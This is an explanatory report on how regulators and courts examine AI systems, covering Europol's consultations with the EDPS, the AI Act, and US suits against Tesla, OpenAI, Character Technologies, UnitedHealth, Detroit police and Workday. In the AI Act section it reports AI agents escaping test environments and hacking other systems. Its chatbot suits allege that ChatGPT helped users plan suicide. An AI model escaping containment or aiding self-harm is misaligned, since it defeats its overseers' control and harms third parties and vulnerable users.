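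The request also did not properly describe the processing. The supervisor could not tell how Europol would reach a suitable accuracy, when it would retrain the models, or what would happen if the training data contained errors. He was fairly satisfied with the plan for staff to check every result. He reviewed only documents, and his main finding was that they were inadequate for assessing whether the project was lawful.

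By then the project had already ended, in February 2021 by Solomon's account, after the EDPS had signalled that it would monitor the work more closely. That June, Europol adopted a written policy on machine-learning tools, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021). In September, ten EDPS inspectors visited The Hague and found that Europol had written all the documents about the models' development after that development had stopped. So part of the work had gone ahead without the record that a consultation is supposed to examine.

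Europol never used the models in an investigation. This counts as a stopped deployment, although Europol's analysts thought the risk of wrongly implicating someone was minimal.

An amendment to Europol's rules in 2022 gave it explicit powers to develop AI, and consultation has since become routine. In 2025 the EDPS issued eight opinions on Europol's plans, and Europol withdrew a ninth request. Several concerned its "Machine Learning Toolbox", a set of models for analysing seized data. The procedure also delayed a tool meant to protect children's privacy by finding faces in images and blurring those of minors. Europol paused the consultation because it was unclear which rules governed training on publicly available data.

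The clearest case of a consultation that changed a system is Europol's plan to use NeoFace Watch, a face recognition program from the Japanese company NEC. The EDPS warned that the program might be less accurate on minors. Europol then excluded children under 12, Solomon reports. But an opinion written before use is limited by the evidence submitted with the request. Europol had supported its choice of program with accuracy studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which used no images from the internet or surveillance cameras, the kinds Europol handles.

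Supervisors can inspect an agency after giving it an opinion. The EDPS inspected Europol in July 2025, and its *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026) lists what it checked, including the controls on false positives and bias and whether Europol had followed the earlier opinion. Another system automatically forwards American reports of child abuse images to national police. The EDPS foresaw that wrong matches could have "severe consequences" for innocent people and asked for safeguards. The service had handled more than 780,000 reports by February 2025, but Solomon could not establish how many were accurate, because Europol leaves that assessment to the national police.

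Prior consultation cannot check a system that the supervisor has not heard of. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* quotes former insiders on an intelligence tool known inside Europol as the "Pressure Cooker", and concludes that Europol appears to have concealed it from the EDPS for years. An employee warned management about the tool in October 2022, according to heise online's *Pressure Cooker*. Europol denies hiding anything. In Biometric Update's *Europol operated shadow IT systems without data safeguards*, it says the tool is simply its "Internet-Facing Operational Environment", which it runs in consultation with the EDPS. But the EDPS's review of its 2025 consultations still refers to a "proposed" environment of that description. If they are the same, the formal review came more than two years after staff began using the tool, much as it apparently did in Nice.

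### Chatbots and the Irish regulator

Google, Meta and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the EU's supervision of them. It has delayed two chatbots, although it has no power to license them.

In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. The Commission replied publicly that it had seen neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment. Google postponed the launch until 13 July and in the meantime gave users more information and more control over their data. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train its AI on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users after the Commission asked it to. Its assistant, Meta AI, reached the EU only in March 2025, and the training began that May, with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

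The regulator obtained these changes to information and consent through talks, backed by powers it could use later. It did not vet what the chatbot would tell users in either case, and a good deal of injury litigation in the United States starts with what a chatbot told a user.

The Commission also investigates whether companies did the advance work at all. In September 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, the language model that powered Bard. Google had released the model sixteen months earlier. In April 2025 the Commission announced an inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. Both inquiries use ordinary enforcement powers to check, after the fact, whether a company met a duty that applied beforehand.

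### The AI Act

The AI Act adds two advance checks for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on welfare benefits. Users of these systems are responsible for one of the checks. Under Article 27, public bodies and certain companies, including lenders that score people's credit, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They describe how, how often and on whom they will use the system, what harm it might do, and who will oversee it. They send the result to an authority but need not wait for approval.

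This assessment overlaps heavily with the one under the GDPR, and the Act lets organisations build on the earlier document. Pandit and Rintamäki found that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses on the Act's list already require a data protection impact assessment, and the other three may.

The second check is conformity assessment, in which the maker must show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements on training data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, makers do this assessment themselves and sign their own declaration. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices. A maker may also decide that a listed system performs too minor a task to count as high-risk. So here too, self-assessment determines who gets checked, and a maker that misjudges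 its system faces no consequences until someone notices.

The EDPS spent 2025 preparing for these duties to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the main general check before use is the older one in Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR.

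The European Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their makers need no permission to release them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its first big test concerns events before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

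Some lawyers argue that the Act does not reach such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which is a poor description of an agent escaping from a laboratory test. The Commission has a better argument in the duties on makers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if nothing before release counted. A company could reply that the duty applies only once the model is on sale, when the company must look back at risks from development. On that reading, an unreleased model could break into a stranger's computers before the Act's advance checks began, and the stranger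 would have to rely on other laws, or sue.

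## What do US injury suits over AI examine, and what have they found?

People hurt by AI systems in the United States usually sue under state tort law. The suit may be the first time anyone outside the company examines the system closely, because US law did not require Tesla, OpenAI or Character Technologies to get approval before releasing the products discussed here. Carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency licenses chatbots.

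### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done, that the breach caused her harm, and that she suffered actual damage, such as an injury or a death in the family. To prove causation, she must show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the breach and would not have happened without it.

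In most states, a product liability claimant must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. A manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design, rarely fits software, because every copy is the same. The judge in the Tesla case dismissed that claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence of such a departure, according to WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side. So AI cases depend on the other two kinds of defect, a bad design and a missing warning.

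Florida, where the Tesla and Character.AI cases began, has two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the product's dangers against its benefits. The choice of test matters a good deal for AI because only the risk-utility test counts the product's benefits to people in the maker's favor.

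Lawyers often plead the same facts as both strict product liability and negligence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both theories.

Causation is where the companies put up most of their defence, because an AI system rarely hurts anyone without somebody else acting too.

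| Suit | What the claimants blame | Whom or what the company blames |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Driver assistance that worked on unsuitable roads, with poor warnings | The driver, who was looking for his phone |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot that drew a 14-year-old into a harmful attachment | Nobody yet: it argued that the law protects the chatbot's words |
| Raine v. OpenAI | A chatbot that failed to protect a suicidal user | Earlier illness, and use that broke its terms |
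| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | A prediction tool that took the place of doctors | Nobody: it says that doctors made every denial |

### Product, speech or somebody else's words

Courts have long treated ideas differently from goods. Two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that they could not use product liability against the publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product. A company can argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's reply. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, settles part of this question by counting software as a product.

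Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check would count as design. A chatbot's habit of declaring love is harder to classify, because the company can call it expression and the family can call it a feature.

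The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports that the judge wrote she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive that output. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Futurism notes is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

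Critics thought the judge had moved too quickly. The free-speech organisation FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that a chatbot's replies to a user are speech. These objections have force, because families who blamed songs and films for suicides have generally lost in court. But songs and films don't reply to their audience, and the chatbot suits depend heavily on what the chatbot replied. Even if chatbot output is speech, companies could still be liable for it, as professionals sometimes are when they negligently give clients bad advice.

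Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. It protects a social network from most suits over its users' posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its maker struggles to argue that someone else provided them, although it can reply that the model learned from other people's text and responds to the user's prompt. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to apply the statute to a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the plaintiffs, whose sons had died in a speeding car, were challenging the app's design. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case.

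Rulings at this stage decide only whether a case may continue. Law professor Eric Goldman warns in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

### The Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver is supposed to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who had stopped to look at the stars with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, and severely injured him.

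Tesla had won earlier cases by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could accuse them of misusing the car.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a jury should hear the claims about design and warnings. McGee had admitted driving carelessly but also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that Bloom let the warning claim proceed partly because a driver might struggle to find the risks described in a manual shown on the car's touchscreen. In August the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million and added $200 million in punitive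 damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

The trial revealed evidence that no regulator had published. According to the Washington Post, a specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered a record of the crash from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla said the accusation of a cover-up was false and had inflamed the jury. Either way, the plaintiffs got the record because they had a lawsuit and access to the car.

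The underlying weakness was known well before the verdict. In 2017, after an earlier death in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes, recommended that carmakers stop systems like Autopilot from working on roads they were not designed for. Tesla's manual said the steering function was meant for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. A regulator prompted the main change to the system, some twenty months before the verdict. In December 2023, after a federal investigation that began in 2021, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the alerts to inattentive drivers. By the time the judge upheld the verdict, Tesla had also rebranded Autopilot, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It is hard to credit the jury with that change,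 because California's motor vehicle department had been pursuing the company over the name since 2022.

Tesla's lawyers wrote that McGee had pressed the accelerator in the seconds before the crash, overriding Autopilot, and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. NetChoice, a trade association that joined a brief for the company, says the award applies today's industry standards to a 2019 car. That is a real risk in suits over fast-moving technology, because jurors decide them several years after the event. The argument is weaker in this case because an official body had recommended the missing safeguard in 2017, two years before the crash.

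Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. On 9 July several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Electrek reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

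Most Autopilot suits never reach a jury. In April 2024, just as the trial was about to start, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash, and asked the court to keep the amount secret. Weeks after the Benavides verdict, it settled two more Autopilot cases on confidential terms. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Had it accepted, the crash data would probably not have become public.

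### Chatbots and self-harm

Garcia's suit produced a record of what one child and one chatbot had written to each other over months, which no safety review before release could have contained. Her complaint quoted sexual and romantic exchanges with a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Garcia did not get to read all of the messages, and she told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had claimed her son's last ones as trade secrets (Garcia, 2025).

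Character Technologies published a list of safety measures on the day she sued, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. It made its biggest change in November 2025, thirteen months after the first complaint, when it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. No court had ordered the ban. By then other families had sued and senators had taken up the issue, so the ban can't be attributed to one suit alone.

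In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Garcia had sued Google because the app's founders had developed similar chatbots there, and claimed that Google had helped them. A trial might have shown what the founders and Google knew about the risks to children. The settlement ended the case before any appeals court could rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

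The Raine case is ongoing. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their complaint draws on his chat logs and on records from OpenAI's moderation software, which they say flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. It also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If these allegations are true, OpenAI had a working warning system and did not act on its warnings, which in negligence law is evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A reviewer who saw only the software's accuracy figures before deployment would have judged it favorably.

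OpenAI responded the same day with a blog post about the safeguards it hoped to improve, and acknowledged that its safety training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In September it added parental controls, including alerts to parents when the system flags a teenager as possibly in distress.

The company's defence, filed that November, disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years. Either claim could persuade a jury. The family could answer that a company has more reason to take care when it knows a user is vulnerable, and that telling him to seek help is not enough if the chatbot also helps with a plan. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use.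 Metz reported for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called that argument "disturbing" because Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

On 6 November 2025 the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, sued over his suicide, which they blame on ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 state suits against OpenAI so that they could share discovery, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). They include a suit over a murder-suicide, and a separate federal case over the same deaths is also going ahead. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif.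 judge maps path forward* (2026).

Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more cases on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED's Nisa Khan (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. A filter for dangerous words would flag neither word. By 1 December the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, and no jury had heard any of the coordinated cases.

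Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped people plan suicide or violence. OpenAI points to its age-specific protections and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

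The states' suits avoid part of the causation problem. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public can usually win by proving that the statements were deceptive, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Its suit can also cover all users at once. A state has less reason than a grieving family to accept a confidential settlement, because its officials answer to voters.

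### One death among millions of users

OpenAI and Tesla can both argue that one terrible case is weak evidence of a system's overall effect. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die whatever the chatbot writes, and it may have saved others by telling them to call someone. Only the deaths lead to lawsuits, so judges see a very unrepresentative sample. After the verdict against it, Tesla similarly argued that the award would "chill innovation" and "harm road safety" (Fortune, 2025).

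The argument is statistically right, because no number of tragic transcripts can show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate. The companies' own figures don't settle whether their products increase or reduce harm either. Tesla's safety report for the second quarter of 2025 gave one crash for every 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot, against one for every 702,000 miles on American roads generally. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. OpenAI's estimate gives the number of people in danger but not what happened to them.

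This argument is weaker as law, because courts in tort cases consider whether the defendant could reasonably have prevented the particular injury. A hospital that saves thousands of patients still pays when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside one of them. A product that does good on balance can still lack a cheap safeguard, which is roughly what the jury found about Autopilot.

The companies have a stronger case when a safeguard would itself hurt people. The Raines asked the court to require ChatGPT to automatically end any conversation about suicide methods. That rule might have saved their son, but it might also cut off people who have nobody else to talk to. Finding out which effect is larger would mean comparing outcomes across many users, and only the company has the data to do that. Plaintiffs can get some of the data through discovery, but a jury still decides one family's case, and its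 verdict may push every chatbot company towards the same rule.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Figures on overall effects were available early in the dispute over UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, but the law let the judge make little use of them. The insurer runs Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the federal health scheme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program, nH Predict, that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital.

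Patients and the families of patients who had died sued on 14 November 2023, alleging that the insurer had used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgment and cut off care that patients still needed. According to the complaint, over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. The complaint also alleges that the company pays whenever an appeal nears the last stage, which would also raise the reversal rate.

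Patients must normally finish a four-level appeal process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them because of two allegations, which he had to accept as true at that stage. The plaintiffs alleged that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid when a case neared the end of the process. If so, almost nobody could finish the appeals and sue.

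He then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law on Medicare Advantage governs how insurers make coverage decisions and displaces state rules on the same subject. He therefore could not consider whether it was reasonable to use the program or to deny coverage. The remaining claims concerned the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could try to prove that software had made them. An insurer whose documents disclosed that it used an algorithm might have avoided the suit altogether, however bad the algorithm was.

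According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and some 122 doctors make every denial without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program's estimate to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the case. This account is more detailed than the position Judge Tunheim recorded a year earlier, when the company denied any use of nH Predict, perhaps meaning any use in coverage decisions. The program could still influence a denial that a doctor signs, because the review date affects whose care comes into question and when.

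The company also said that coordinators had stopped using the program for prior authorisations, the approvals given before care begins, in May 2023. That was two months after the health news site STAT published an investigation and one month after Medicare's regulator issued new rules on such reviews. Either may have contributed to the change, but this suit did not, because it was filed six months after it.

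The most damaging figure came from the Senate's investigations subcommittee, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because naviHealth took over the reviewing as well as supplying the software, the figure does not isolate the software's effect. The subcommittee, which had the power to demand documents, was able to find a pattern across all patients while the parties to the lawsuit were still arguing over preliminary questions.

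In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, along with records from the company's internal AI Review Board. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) did not require the company to produce the program's source code, rules and data, which the court considered irrelevant to a claim about contract wording. The plaintiffs can thus find out who relied on the program but not how accurate it is. The public has not seen most of the nearly 55,000 pages UnitedHealth had produced by February 2026, and in 2024 the court kept dozens of exhibits under seal.

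The case against UnitedHealth has not settled, and the court has not ruled on whether it can proceed for all affected members. The docket kept by Georgetown Law lists nine scheduling orders between January and September 2026. The plaintiffs propose, as one measure of loss, the amount members overpaid for their plans (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). If they win on that measure, members who never needed a nursing home could be compensated on the same basis as those who lost their place in one. UnitedHealth wants to raise the filed-rate doctrine as a defense, under which courts do not second-guess prices that a regulator has accepted.

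## What do US civil-rights suits over AI examine, and what have they found?

The patients suing UnitedHealth could keep only their claims about the wording of a contract. People whom an AI system has misidentified, rejected or marked down can sometimes sue under the broader federal civil-rights statutes. They can sue an official or a city for violating their constitutional rights, or challenge a practice that works much worse for one race, sex or age group than for others, which lawyers call disparate impact. None of the leading cases has revealed the AI system's error rate, even though disparate impact depends on what happened to everyone the system judged.

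### Suing the officer or the city

Section 1983, which comes from a law Congress passed in 1871 to curb the Ku Klux Klan, lets people sue anyone who has used state authority to violate their constitutional rights. When police arrest the wrong person after a face recognition match, the suit usually relies on the Fourth Amendment, which requires probable cause for an arrest, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that this person committed the crime. An innocent person who sues must show that the police lacked probable cause, because arresting the wrong person on good evidence does not violate the Constitution.

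This is harder when a judge has approved an arrest warrant, because the claimant generally has to show that the officer misled the judge, by a false statement or a reckless omission, and that an honest application would have failed. The legal reference site FindLaw raises this problem in the case of Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She is now suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

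The officer also has qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the right they violated was already clearly established, usually by an earlier decision on similar facts. Courts may not have made such a decision about a new technology. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, made that kind of argument after arresting Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud at a bank where Osorio had not been. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith rejected it for now in November 2026. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing.

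A city has no such immunity, but since the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Monell* it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count if the city knew of the danger and did nothing. A city with no rule on using matches is therefore easier to sue than one with a good rule. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the Florence police already treated matches only as leads, which helps his case against the detective but would make it hard to blame the city.

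In Reno, Nevada, a casino's face recognition system flagged a truck driver, Jason Killinger, and police detained him. His suit alleges that untrained officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face recognition matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The allegation has not been proven, but if it is, the case will have shown a problem across a whole department, which an arrest case seldom does.

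### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

The first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind took place in Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the arrested man, Robert Williams, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. After someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in 2018, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the state police, whose software returned a possible match to Williams's expired driving licence. Officers then put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and knew the thief only from the same video. The contractor picked Williams. The detective left these weaknesses out of his warrant application, and in January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours.

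Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021. He alleged that the detective had misled the judge, and that Detroit had no face recognition policy and had not trained its officers. Discovery produced depositions from city officials, an internal police memorandum about the arrest, and expert reports on the software, eyewitness identification and police practice. The parties settled on 28 June 2024, before a jury heard the evidence. The city admitted no liability. It paid $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

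The rules that came with the money are the more interesting part. Detroit had barred arrests based solely on a match since 2019, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Yet in February 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. The policy left a gap because a lineup could supply the additional evidence. When face recognition software gets a search wrong, it tends to return someone who looks like the culprit, and a witness who sees that person among random faces will tend to choose them. The police then believe they have a match and a witness, although the witness has only repeated the software's mistake. In *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

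The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), closes this gap. Officers need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before putting him in a lineup because of a match, and they can't seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and any warrant request must include a report listing whatever makes the image unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. For four years, the city may not weaken these protections and the federal court can enforce them.

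Detroit's police submitted 115 search requests in 2020. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. The department credits the new rules for the decline. Williams's suit probably wasn't the only cause, because the police chief had already announced tighter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff made her case public, according to ABC News.

None of this gives an error rate. The settlement required the police to audit every arrest and warrant between February 2017 and August 2023 that followed a match. The police have finished the audit, but they could not immediately supply a summary of the findings when BridgeDetroit asked in 2026. The auditors had to check whether officers had independent evidence, not whether they had arrested the right person. The department also told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many matches led to an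 arrest or a conviction. About 60% of the 2020 searches produced a possible match, but nobody has published how often the software named the right person.

### Fifteen known arrests

When Woodruff sued, the ACLU said she was the sixth person known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in spring 2026. On 10 June the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15, in ten states. Kentucky was not among them, so Osorio's case probably brings the total to at least 16.

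A wrongful arrest joins the list of known cases only if the victim learns that face recognition led the police to her. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The Maryland police did not tell the court that her name had come from face recognition, and her case became public only in 2026. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after a face-recognition match and that many of them never learned of the match. Nathan Wessler, the ACLU lawyer who represented Robert Williams, told A&E Crime + Investigation that the known cases are a massive undercount.

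Fifteen is therefore a minimum, and there is no reliable total of searches to divide it by. Lawsuits brought by people who found out about a mistake cannot show whether fifteen in many years of searches is a small number, as a police chief might say, or whether most mistakes never surface, as a critic might. A suit that Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, filed in June 2026 might reveal more, because one of the defendants is the sheriff's office that runs the statewide face recognition system. If its search logs come out in discovery, someone could at least count the searches.

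### Unequal effects and the four-fifths comparison

The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Constitution bars only intentional discrimination, so claims about unequal effects, called disparate-impact claims, depend on statutes. The main statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for jobs and the Fair Housing Act for housing. The Court accepted disparate-impact claims about jobs in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores unrelated to the work. It accepted them for housing in 2015.

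A job applicant must first identify a particular practice and show that it caused a substantial gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant still wins if she can identify an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

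In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding whether a gap in selection rates is large enough to matter. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed on to a recruiter | 240 | 100 |
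| Selection rate | 40% | 25% |

The software passed 25% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, so the older applicants' rate was 62.5% of the younger ones', well short of the 80% set by the four-fifths rule. To reach 80%, it would have had to pass 32% of the older applicants, or 128 people. Judges treat the rule as a guide and usually want to rule out chance as well. They normally look for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations, and this one is nearly five. With a tenth as many applicants and the same two rates, the gap would be about one and a half standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

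A gap between two groups' pass rates doesn't show how often the software was wrong. If it passed 40% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones, and those were the shares who could do the job, it may have made no mistakes. If it had passed a third of each group, it would have satisfied the four-fifths rule even if it chose at random. Finding the errors would require knowing which rejected applicants would have done well, and employers hardly ever learn that.

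Pooling results across employers can also hide a gap. Suppose one employer's software passes 100 of 500 younger applicants (20%) and 10 of 100 older ones (10%), while another's passes half of each group, 50 of 100 younger applicants and 150 of 300 older ones. In the combined figures, older applicants pass more often than younger ones, at 40% against 25%. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

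### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using software from Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In June 2021 he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination laws. The EEOC dismissed his charge in November 2022, and he sued on 21 February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

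He sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. Because Workday was not his prospective employer, he argued that it had acted as the employers' agent, and Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Suing the vendor makes the case potentially much more informative than a claim against one employer, which would reveal at most how that employer's settings treated its own applicants.

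In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a "collective" of applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the suit together. In the order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) called the system's possible disparate impact on applicants over 40 the critical issue, and treated Workday's scoring, sorting and ranking as a single policy. The standard at this stage is low, and judges apply much closer scrutiny once the parties have exchanged evidence (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

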